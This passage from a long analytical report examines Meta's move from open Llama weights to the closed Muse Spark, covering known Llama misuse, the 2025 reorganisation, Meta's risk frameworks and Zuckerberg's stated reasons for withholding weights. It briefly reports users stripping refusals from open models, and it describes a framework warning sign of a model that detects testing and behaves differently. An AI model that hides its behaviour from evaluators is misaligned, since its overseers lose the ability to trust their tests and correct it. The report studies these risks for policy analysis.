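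The other reading is that investigators see only people who are careless or who talk about what they do. The ChatBIT team published a paper, Dougan went on television, and the makers of the surveillance tool asked an American company to fix their code. The role-play servers were publicly accessible, and OnionGPT was advertised. A competent fraudster who runs Llama on a laptop and tells nobody would not appear in any of these reports.

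Some arithmetic shows how little the number of reports can settle. Suppose that investigators expose 2 per cent of the people who misuse private copies. If 50 people do so independently, the chance that none of them comes to light is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

or better than one in three. Five known cases would suggest about 250 in all. If investigators expose half of them, five known cases would suggest only ten. Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely differs between a propaganda network, which has to publish, and someone writing abusive stories at home.

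Counts of reported misuse also make hosted models look worse relative to Llama than they are. Providers of hosted models employ people to search for abuse and publish what they find, while Meta can't search private copies of Llama. If ChatGPT has more reports, that may simply be because OpenAI can monitor how it is used.

If someone used Llama to shut down a hospital or release a dangerous virus, the victims would notice even if they never learned which model had helped. The lack of such an event among the known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that Llama has not made disasters common. The known cases are a weaker guide to everyday fraud and to abuse that people keep to themselves. A fraud victim cannot tell whether a person, ChatGPT or Llama wrote a convincing message. If Llama had made millions of scams slightly cheaper, the losses would appear somewhere in the crime figures, but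 nobody could attribute them to Llama.

### From weaker models to stronger ones

Most of these cases involved small or old models. ChatBIT had 13 billion weights, and the models named in the surveillance code and suspected in the CopyCop case had 8 billion. These models could rewrite a news article or sort social media posts, but not plan a serious cyberattack. Even Llama 3.1 405B never exploited a weakness when Meta tested whether it could hack on its own. The absence of Llama-driven break-ins may therefore be due more to the models' limits than to a lack of people willing to try.

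Some lessons should apply to stronger models too, because they concern how people behave more than the technology. The licence did not stop users from removing refusals whenever it suited them, or hobbyists from sharing the resulting models, which propagandists and criminals then used. One uncensored model made for writing fiction ended up in a criminal service.

The marginal risk is much harder to project. Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate of the risk from software flaws on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but it needs re-examining with each more capable release. The record of mild harm comes from models that were no better than existing tools, so it gives little guidance about a model that is better than those tools.

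Hardware requirements have limited misuse to some extent so far. SentinelOne found that models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common on exposed machines because they fit on ordinary equipment. Muse Spark Open is too large for most hobbyists, but groups that can afford to run it privately, such as intelligence agencies and large criminal organisations, are also less likely to leave a server open or discuss their methods publicly.

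## The 2025 reorganisation, from press reports and insiders

Most of the people who built Muse Spark had not worked on Llama. Between 2023 and 2025, responsibility for Meta's language models passed from FAIR, its research laboratory, to a product group and then to Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), whose first model was closed. Most accounts of the reasons for these changes come from journalists, who spoke to a few named executives, former employees and anonymous sources.

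### From a research laboratory to a product group

Zuckerberg and LeCun founded FAIR in December 2013. Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that LeCun asked before taking the job whether Facebook would publish its research, and Zuckerberg told him not to worry because the company already published its software. In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into its virtual reality division, and many researchers left.

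On 27 February 2023, three days after Meta announced LLaMA, Zuckerberg set up a separate product group for generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple, led it and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Axios's *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) quotes Zuckerberg's plans for chat features in WhatsApp and filters in Instagram. Researchers with longer-term projects stayed outside the group.

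Accounts differ on which team built Llama 2. Goldman (2025), in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*, credits FAIR and says the product group took over afterwards. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, credits the product group with Llama 2 and every later version. Both may be partly right, since Zuckerberg had drawn some of the new product group from FAIR.

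Zuckerberg himself decided to publish Llama 2. LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked LLaMA weights had surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote to LeCun, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, urging them to open the model fully, and the leaders began debating it in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, were in favour. Other executives asked how Meta would make money from a free product, and what would happen if someone used it for hacking. LeCun's account ties the leak to Llama 2 more directly than anything Meta said in 2023. But he had wanted open research since 2013, so the leak may have strengthened his argument without changing anyone's mind.

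FAIR was meanwhile losing people. The LLaMA paper had 14 authors, and more than half had left Meta within six months of its publication. The Information, a technology news site, reported that many left after a fight over computing power with another Meta team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. In January 2024 Zuckerberg put FAIR under Cox as well. Pineau said this made sense because her team's work often reached products within months, while a former FAIR leader called the move a "blow".

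Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years at Meta, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Goldman then interviewed seven former employees. Several said that FAIR had been withering for years and got less computing power than the product teams. Meta replied that it remained strongly committed to FAIR and that it did not comment on how it divided computing power. LeCun described the change as "a new beginning" that would free FAIR for long-term work on what he called advanced machine intelligence.

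One of these former employees had left in 2021 and another in 2023, so neither could describe the laboratory of 2025 first-hand. Not all of the former employees regretted the change. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, thought companies should leave fundamental research to universities and that it would be "great if FAIR disappears".

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

On 4 April 2025 The Information reported, citing people close to the matter, that Meta had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it did worse than expected on technical benchmarks. MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025), which summarises the report, adds that Meta might postpone it again. Meta released Scout and Maverick on Saturday 5 April, and the dispute over Maverick's LMArena rating followed.

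Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It used 288 billion weights at each step (Crouse, 2025, *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*), about 17 times as many as Maverick. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the project, that Meta had planned to launch Behemoth at LlamaCon in April, then postponed it to June, and then to the autumn or later. These people said that engineers were struggling to make the model much better. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* also mentions growing tension inside the company. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

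In July the research firm SemiAnalysis was already writing about Behemoth's "epic fail". Meta had not published the weights, so it could still cancel the model.

### A phone call and a new laboratory

Shortly after the Llama 4 release, Zuckerberg sent a WhatsApp message to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old co-founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the account that the two men gave on a podcast in October 2026. Their call lasted about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He advised Zuckerberg to rely on a few very good people and to be willing to start again. Zuckerberg said that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4".

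In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale, and Wang joined Meta. Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* puts the price at roughly $14 billion, and other reports give figures of up to $15 billion. The deal took five or six weeks from the first call, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of another interview with Wang.

On 30 June Zuckerberg combined Meta's AI teams into MSL, with Wang as chief AI officer. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, treated this as a bet that money, talent and computing power would be enough to win. In August Wang reorganised the division again, into four parts (Fortune, 2025): TBD Lab, which builds the main language models; FAIR; a products group under Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; and an infrastructure group.

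TBD Lab sat beside Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that required a special badge. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a walk through it in September 2025, when the journalist saw a couple of dozen researchers. Zuckerberg told the journalist that he wanted the smallest group that could hold the whole project in their heads, with few managers and more computing power per researcher than any other laboratory. He had also stopped setting deadlines because he thought they would make researchers settle for less than "the full thing".

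In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, in FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but none in TBD Lab. LeCun announced his departure in November. His new company in Paris is named Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, after the goal he had set for FAIR in April.

Some of the new recruits also left. Ruoming Pang, who had come from Apple, left for OpenAI after seven months, according to the Financial Times' June 2026 account, *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge*. Andrew Tulloch waited until Meta had launched the Muse models and assistant, then left in September 2026, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

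### Talk of a closed model

Two weeks after Zuckerberg created MSL, The New York Times reported that Wang and a few other leaders had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The newspaper attributed this to "two people with knowledge of the matter", according to Siegler, a technology columnist who quotes the report. The paper's sources said that Meta had finished training Behemoth but that its performance in internal tests was underwhelming, and that testing stopped once MSL started work.

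The report described discussions of a change that Zuckerberg had not approved. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open source AI was "unchanged" (*Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, reprinted by BusinessGhana). The spokesperson said Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models and had never released everything it developed. In these comments, the spokesperson did not deny the discussions and left room for a closed model. At the end of the month, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

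Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported in December that a model codenamed Avocado would probably appear the following spring and might be closed, so that Meta could sell access to it. The article attributed this to people familiar with Meta's plans.

### The launch of Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It was the first of Meta's main language models since LLaMA with no approved way for outsiders to get the weights. The public could use it for free, but only selected partners got API access. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta also withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, all of which it had at least partly described for Llama 4.

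The results were good, though not the best available.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best rival listed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (ten benchmarks combined) | 52 | 57 (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding Index | 47 | 57 (GPT-5.4) | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 39.9% | 44.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Artificial Analysis |
| MMMU Pro (problems with images) | 81% | 82% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Artificial Analysis |
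| CharXiv Reasoning (charts and figures) | 86.4% | 82.8% (GPT-5.4) | Meta |
| HealthBench Hard (health questions) | 42.8% | 40.1% (GPT-5.4) | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA (searching the web) | 74.8% | 73.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Meta |

Muse Spark leads on all three tests run by Meta and trails on all four run by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm. The tests cover different subjects, and Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the health data, so the scores may all be accurate. But Meta could choose which of its own results to advertise. The model's best-known figure, 58 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, comes from a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel, and is not comparable with the 39.9 per cent in the table. Meta acknowledged "performance gaps" in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Three months later, Meta's *Introducing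 Muse Spark 1.1* claimed large improvements in coding.

Meta also announced that its new training method could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. It had trained a series of small models, fitted a curve relating computation to performance, and worked out how much computation each method needed to reach a given score. This is a standard technique, but outsiders could not repeat the calculation without the method or the small models.

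Meta wrote that it hoped "to open-source future versions of the model", and Zuckerberg promised new open source models in a post on Threads, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta did not explain in either of its two launch announcements why this version was closed. Its shares rose 6 per cent on the day of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

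Few outside companies had API access to Muse Spark by June, according to the Financial Times, so it was hard to assess independently. Meta had written of rebuilding its AI systems "from the ground up", and Wang had said that the team developed the model from scratch. But people familiar with the project told the newspaper that it used code and datasets from Llama 4, and that an attempt to write entirely new training software had run into trouble. Both accounts could be true, because a team can overhaul its methods and still reuse old parts, but Wang's version annoyed people who thought the Llama team deserved some credit.

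### The reasons insiders give

Much of this history relies on unnamed sources. Several of their claims were about future events, so it is possible to check how well informed they were.

| Report | Claim from unnamed sources | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, April 2025 | Meta might postpone Llama 4 again | Meta released it the next day |
| Wall Street Journal, May 2025 | Behemoth would come in the autumn or later | Meta did not release it |
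| New York Times, July 2025 | MSL's leaders were discussing a closed model | Muse Spark was closed |
| New York Times, August 2025 | Meta might shrink its AI division | It cut about 600 jobs in October |
| Bloomberg, December 2025 | A model due in spring might be closed | Meta launched Muse Spark in April |

Futurism's summary of the August report says that Meta had not yet made a final decision on the cuts. The sources evidently knew a good deal about Meta's plans. They may be less reliable about motives, because a person's loyalties affect their account of why colleagues failed much more than their account of a schedule they have seen.

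Weak results are the best-supported reason for the reorganisation. Zuckerberg gave this reason on the record in September 2025 and again a year later, and outsiders could test the published Llama 4 models themselves. LeCun agrees in harsher terms, saying that Zuckerberg "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", according to The Decoder. Weak results explain why Zuckerberg wanted new people, but not why their first model was closed.

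LeCun blamed the weak results on Zuckerberg's pressure to develop AI faster, according to Windows Central. LeCun was leaving to build a different kind of AI, having long argued that language models would not reach human-level intelligence, and he called Wang young and inexperienced. Still, Zuckerberg's decision to stop setting deadlines suggests that he had come to a similar view of the pressure. The broader complaint that Meta's models suffered when a product group took them over from researchers is harder to accept, because the same group built Llama 3, which The Pragmatic Engineer considers the most competitive Llama model.

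The tension between research and products continued under Wang. In 2026 he wanted to prioritise better models, while other leaders wanted to ship products quickly, people familiar with the conversations told the Financial Times. By April a separate product-focused unit was working alongside MSL, and many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bets, according to Fortune (2026). Wang's laboratory also built its own product, a personal assistant called Muse. A team of fewer than 200 people spent seven months making it reliable enough for ordinary consumers and launched it in September.

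New leadership is the most direct explanation for the closed release. Several people told the Financial Times that Wang had argued for more emphasis on proprietary models, which fits the New York Times report from the summer before. LeCun and Pineau, who had argued for opening Llama 2, had both left by the time Muse Spark came out. But no published document records Wang's advice. Meta's reply to the Financial Times praised his record and, at least in the part the paper printed, did not address the claim. Wang cannot have opposed open releases altogether, since MSL published the weights of two models later in 2026.

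The pressure from costs is well documented. Meta expected to spend between 130 and 145 billion dollars on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, up from 72.2 billion in 2025. Wang recalled that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside many times at a meeting in Hawaii in late 2025 to warn him that it would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if the model failed. Only Bloomberg's unnamed sources connect the money to closed weights, though the connection is plausible because closed weights prevent other companies from selling the same model more cheaply. However, Muse Spark was free to the public at launch, and in April 2025, when Meta still published Llama's weights, it was planning to sell businesses access to Llama through an API.

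The insiders said that a model's low scores prompted the reorganisation that led to a closed Muse Spark. None of these people, named or unnamed, attributed the change to harm done with Llama.

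## What Meta said about when it would withhold weights

Unlike most of the insiders' accounts, Meta's public statements are dated and come from named people, mostly Zuckerberg. From 2024 onward he did not rule out withholding a model, and over time he gave more reasons for doing so.

### The case for openness in 2024

On 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview in which Zuckerberg argued for open release but would not promise that Meta would release everything it built. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, summarises a vague exception Zuckerberg made on a podcast that year: if AI's capabilities changed significantly, opening a model might not be safe.

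Three months later Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1. Part of it explained why openness suited Meta's business. Giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not rely on selling access to models. Zuckerberg expected AI to stay so competitive that opening any one model would not give away "a massive advantage" over the next best, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*. He also did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed system, as its apps had long depended on Apple's phones.

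The rest of the letter was about safety. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* reproduces the main arguments. Zuckerberg argued that open systems should be safer because outsiders can inspect them. He said that anyone judging a model's dangers should first ask whether it helps people do more harm than a search engine would. He also argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

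Meta used the search-engine comparison in its own studies of Llama 3.1, which measured the model against the internet alone. Zuckerberg did not say that Meta would hold back a model that failed this comparison, though it could easily have become a rule for withholding weights. His argument about computing power instead favours wide release of models that might do harm. Time reported that many people in AI safety disagreed, warning that open models had already contributed to harms such as deepfakes and could lead to much worse.

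### Meta's risk frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other AI companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop. Meta did so in February 2025 with its Frontier AI Framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta called it a first iteration, and in April 2026 published a second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Both versions sort models into three levels.

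| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development until safeguards lower the risk | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; release only once safeguards lower the risk to moderate |
| High | Do not release until safeguards lower the risk to moderate | Release once safeguards lower the risk to moderate |
| Moderate or lower | Release, with safeguards suited to the type of release | Same |

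Meta changed the heading of its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but the substance changed less, since both versions let it release such a model after making it safe enough. The change for critical models matters more, because the 2025 default was to stop work on them and the 2026 text describes how to continue. However, Meta also widened the critical level to include models that might be dangerous while still in development.

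The second version also added a category for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. One warning sign is a model that can tell when someone is testing it and behaves differently as a result. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely however a model is deployed, including inside the company, so the category gives it little extra reason to keep weights private.

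Meta's framework covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. In one scenario, a small group of people with little or moderate skill succeeds at complex biological work. In another, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that expert teams would need a month or more to find. Meta leaves gradual or partly repairable harms to its other safety processes. None of the known misuse of Llama comes near these thresholds, so Meta could have followed the framework fully and still released every model involved.

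The test is strict in one respect. Meta compares its model with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so on a plain reading Meta could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous model that people can already download. Supporters of open weights often make that argument.

### How the frameworks treat open release

Meta has no separate threshold for publishing weights. Meta wrote in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that introduced the April framework, that the same standards apply to open models, closed models and models available through an API. But a model can meet those standards for one kind of deployment and not for another, because Meta judges the remaining risk for a particular kind of deployment.

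Meta first tests a version of the model without safeguards and assigns it a risk level, then adds safeguards and estimates how much risk is left. For the hosted Muse Spark, the safeguards included filters on Meta's servers and automatic monitoring of live traffic, which Meta wanted because "no evaluation is exhaustive". The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* accordingly found the remaining risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", Meta's own assistant, but this finding did not cover a downloadable copy.

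Meta's framework implies that the company could host a model but not publish its weights if safety training alone leaves the model high-risk, while filters and monitoring bring the risk down to moderate. Meta doesn't state this rule explicitly, but it is the clearest condition for withholding weights in anything the company has published. How strict the rule is depends on whether Meta counts safety training that an attacker could remove. The framework requires evaluators to consider how someone might enhance a model's capabilities, which suggests that Meta should rely little on such training.

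In July 2026 Meta was still assessing models under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it used for Muse Spark 1.1. When it published the weights of Muse Spark Open that October, it cited a third name, the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which covers "the most severe risks". Meta announced that the model had met this framework's release thresholds. In the announcement, it did not list the thresholds or explain whether they were stricter than those of April, looser or the same.

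In the April framework, Meta also promised a preparedness report for each major release and said that moving a model from closed to open was a reason to update its existing report promptly. Meta had not yet published the full report on Muse Spark Open when it released the weights.

### The letter and the earnings call of July 2025

Zuckerberg raised the possibility of withholding models most prominently in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter Meta published in his name on 30 July 2025, a month after he created Meta Superintelligence Labs. He argued for giving everyone a powerful AI of their own. But he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

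The letter does not specify the concerns. Nolan says they include the danger that AI could become a force for "replacing large swaths of society", but Zuckerberg used that phrase in a later passage about what people would choose to do with AI, where he was criticising companies that want to automate most work. He did not connect the point with open weights.

Asked on an earnings call the same day whether his thinking had changed, Zuckerberg said it had not particularly, according to Engadget. He said Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed, and he expected it to remain a leader in open releases. He gave two reasons for withholding models. The first was that some were becoming so big that most outsiders could not practically use them, and Meta was wondering whether sharing those was useful or "primarily helping competitors". The second was safety, as AI approached "real superintelligence".

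The argument about size is weak. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published on the day of the 2024 letter, already needed about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, far more than most people had. But hosting companies could run it, and developers could use its output to train smaller models. Meta later published Muse Spark Open, which has twice as many weights.

A year before his remark about competitors, Zuckerberg had dismissed the idea that open release gave away much of an advantage. Now he cited that same concern as a reason to keep a model private, and he did not say what had changed his mind. The concern is hard to separate from the argument about size, because a model that only large companies can run will mostly benefit large companies.

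The safety part of Zuckerberg's answer was the most consistent with what he had said before. In April 2024 he had made an exception for a significant change in capability, and superintelligence would certainly be one. But he again gave no test for recognising such a change. His letter began by claiming that superintelligence was "now in sight", which could have meant that the exception was about to apply or was still years away.

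### Wide distribution as a theory of safety

Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that Meta published with the weights of Muse Glimmer.

The essay develops the 2024 argument about keeping bad actors in check. Zuckerberg rejects the hope that a developer can perfect one benevolent superintelligence, because people disagree about what is good and a single system would have to favour some people over others. He would rather rely on a "balance of power" among many people and businesses whose AI agents compete. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he says one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one,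 people would use them to repair their systems.

These examples work best where attack and defence are similar tasks, as when two lawyers argue the same case before the same judge. Someone who releases a virus needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to develop a vaccine and get it to millions of people. Zuckerberg partly accepts this difference, and for biological and chemical risks he proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He also urges humility, since harmful compounds have been within reach of bad actors for decades but have rarely become a serious problem.

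He then writes that Meta and others should adjust their strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". This fits badly with the framework Meta had published four months earlier, which requires it to act when tests show that a model could substantially help someone carry out an attack, before anyone has been hurt. If Meta waited for harm to occur, it would be too late to withhold any weights already published. The essay does say that developers should keep working to reduce these risks in their models, so Zuckerberg was probably not proposing to drop the tests.

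Meta could deliver most of what the essay promises without releasing weights. It could run personal agents for billions of people on its own servers, in free versions or at prices set by auction. Zuckerberg calls open source "a positive and important force" but commits Meta only to "resume releasing some open source models soon". The essay's section on self-improving AI suggests that computing power matters more than access to weights. He worries that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity and so outweigh everyone else. A free model on a home computer would do little to offset that advantage.

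Critics attacked the essay from different sides. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment". He wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and turn to tools that people can control. Aguirre and Zuckerberg both fear that people will lose power over AI. They disagree about whether competition between many strong systems would prevent this or speed it up, which nobody has yet been able to test.

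Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, agreed with most of what the essay said about openness but mistrusted Zuckerberg. In *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he argues that Facebook did more than anyone to replace an open web with a closed one, and sued people who tried to build on top of Facebook. He thinks Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentrated power when Meta no longer had it. This is a good reason to ask how long Meta would hold to its balance-of-power argument if its position improved, though it doesn't refute the argument. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that often campaigns against Meta, also accepted the essay's case for open source AI.

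### Wang's remark in October 2026

Alexandr Wang gave the plainest account of Meta's practice when the company released Muse Spark Open. Kitson, relying on Bloomberg, reports that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wanted to keep offering good open alternatives. Kitson paraphrases Wang secondhand and does not explain what "performance" meant, so the reasons are less certain than the general rule. The rule matches Meta's practice that week, when Muse Wonder was closed and the older Muse Spark 1.2 was open.

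Kitson sees a conflict with a recent podcast on which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their strongest models secret. In the August essay, Zuckerberg likewise named labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves" as the most dangerous scenario for human control over AI. Kitson and Zuckerberg can both be right on the essay's terms, because Meta offered Muse Wonder to developers through an API from the first day rather than keeping it to itself. But API customers cannot inspect a model's workings or keep a copy that Meta cannot change, and the 2024 letter had promised them those benefits from openness.

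Wang expected open source AI to dominate the industry, wanted the United States to remain its centre, and welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open.

### Whether the position changed

Meta arguably just began to use an exception to open release that it had always had. Zuckerberg had stated one in April 2024, before the largest Llama release. Meta had also held back models for safety reasons before then. In June 2023 it declined to release Voicebox, a program that could imitate voices, because of the risk of misuse, and it delayed the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 for lack of testing. Zuckerberg was right when he told investors in 2025 that Meta had never released everything openly.

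The exception had been for dangerous models, but Meta did not cite danger when it first withheld the weights of a main model, Muse Spark. It could have, since the model appeared to be high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards in Meta's own tests. Meta gave no reason at launch, and Bloomberg reasonably called the release a pivot from the earlier strategy. Six months later, Meta released the weights of a newer version of the same model.

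Meta's default also reversed. In 2024 it published the most capable model it had finished, and outsiders could expect it to publish the next one unless something alarming turned up. On Wang's account, they should expect the most capable model to stay closed. His condition differs from the one Zuckerberg gave in 2024 because it depends on a model's place among Meta's own products, so a model might become eligible for release simply because Meta had built a better one. Waiting may be safer if defences improve in the meantime, but Wang is not reported to have made that argument.

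Meta therefore kept its old safety exception and added a commercial one that its chief executive had argued against in 2024. This is a change of position, although Meta described it as continuity. The internal debates over a closed model also suggest a change.

### What the statements commit Meta to

| Statement | Reason to withhold weights | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast, April 2024 | A significant change in capability | None |
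| Open source letter, July 2024 | None given | None |
| First framework, February 2025 | High or critical risk that safeguards cannot lower | To follow the process until Meta revises it |
| Letter and call, July 2025 | Safety near superintelligence; size; helping competitors | None |
| Second framework, April 2026 | Same as in 2025, with loss of control added | To follow the process and publish reports on major releases |
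| Essay, August 2026 | Failure to meet safety criteria approved by the board | To give the board that role; to open "some" models |
| Wang, October 2026 | Being Meta's most advanced technology | None |

None of these statements obliges Meta to publish the weights of any particular model. The essay promised "some" open models, and Meta met that promise the same day by releasing Glimmer. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". It did so a little over nine weeks later.

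The frameworks come closest to a binding rule on withholding weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework of this kind and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act probably covers Meta. But each developer sets its own thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new text and its reasons. Meta also left itself some discretion by promising to protect the weights of critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

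Kitson notes that Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which still applies to Meta. In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that competition and liability gave AI companies enough reason to act on safety individually, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026).

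That leaves most of the checking to Meta itself. The April framework lets the chief AI officer, Wang, who also runs the laboratory that builds the models, or a director of alignment and risk whom he supervises, approve a release. The August essay would add a check from outside that laboratory, with Meta's board approving the safety criteria for releases and reviewing whether each release met them. Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence.

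The essay does not say whether the board could stop a release or would review each one beforehand. These questions matter most for open weights. The board's independence is also limited, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

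## Whether Meta's openness depended on trailing the frontier

Zuckerberg gave different reasons at different times for publishing weights and for withholding them. Meta's history also broadly fits a more cynical explanation, though several individual decisions fit it badly. The explanation is that a company gives its models away when it is behind, because few people would pay for them, and stops when it has something worth selling. Meta opened Llama while OpenAI led, and kept its best model closed once that model came near the top.

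### What the hypothesis predicts

When customers can download a free model nearly as good as the leading companies' paid ones, or rent it from any of several hosting companies, the leaders have to cut their prices. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a fear that models will become a commodity, which they think would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it could start such a price war at little cost. It would also attract developers, who build tools for its models and find faults in them for free.

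If Meta planned to be open only while it trailed the frontier, it should have opened its best models while it was behind, closed them as it caught up, and opened them again whenever it slipped back. The size of the gap should matter too. A model far below the leaders takes few customers from them, so giving models away should appeal most to a company that is close behind. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, which caused a stir in January 2025, but they think that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

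### Meta's position at each release

Two indexes help to compare Meta's models with others. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 42 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the first months of 2026, eight points on this index represented about four months of progress. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis uses fewer tests and changes them more often, so scores from different versions can't be compared. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that had become too easy and added two harder ones. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version in which five of the nine tests were new or revised.

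| Date | Model | Weights | Position at the time | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open | Far behind GPT-4 | Meta's paper |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 128 (GPT-4o: 129) | Epoch |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 32nd place | LMArena |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | 155 (GPT-5.4 Pro: 158) | Epoch |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Beat two models of its size on half the tests | Meta |
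| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | 62, third place | Artificial Analysis |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Closed | 56 (Claude Opus 5.5: 58) | Artificial Analysis |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | 39 (Claude Opus 5.5: 58) | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | Muse Ember | Closed | 36 (Claude Opus 5.5: 58, two weeks earlier) | Artificial Analysis, new version |

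Llama 2 and Llama 4 fit the hypothesis, since Meta was well behind when it released them. Llama 4 was too weak to compete with the leaders, though. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes four earlier Llama releases in a timeline of key open-weight models but omits Llama 4.

Muse Glimmer is hardly a test of whether Meta's openness depended on trailing the frontier. It runs on a home computer, and Meta compared it with Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, not with models near the frontier. A company can publish a model of that size without giving up much, whether it is ahead or behind.

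### Llama 3.1 and Muse Spark

Meta was close to the leaders when it released Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page gives the model a score of 128. Epoch gives the original GPT-4 126 and GPT-4o 129, although the GPT-4o version it scored came out four months after Llama 3.1.

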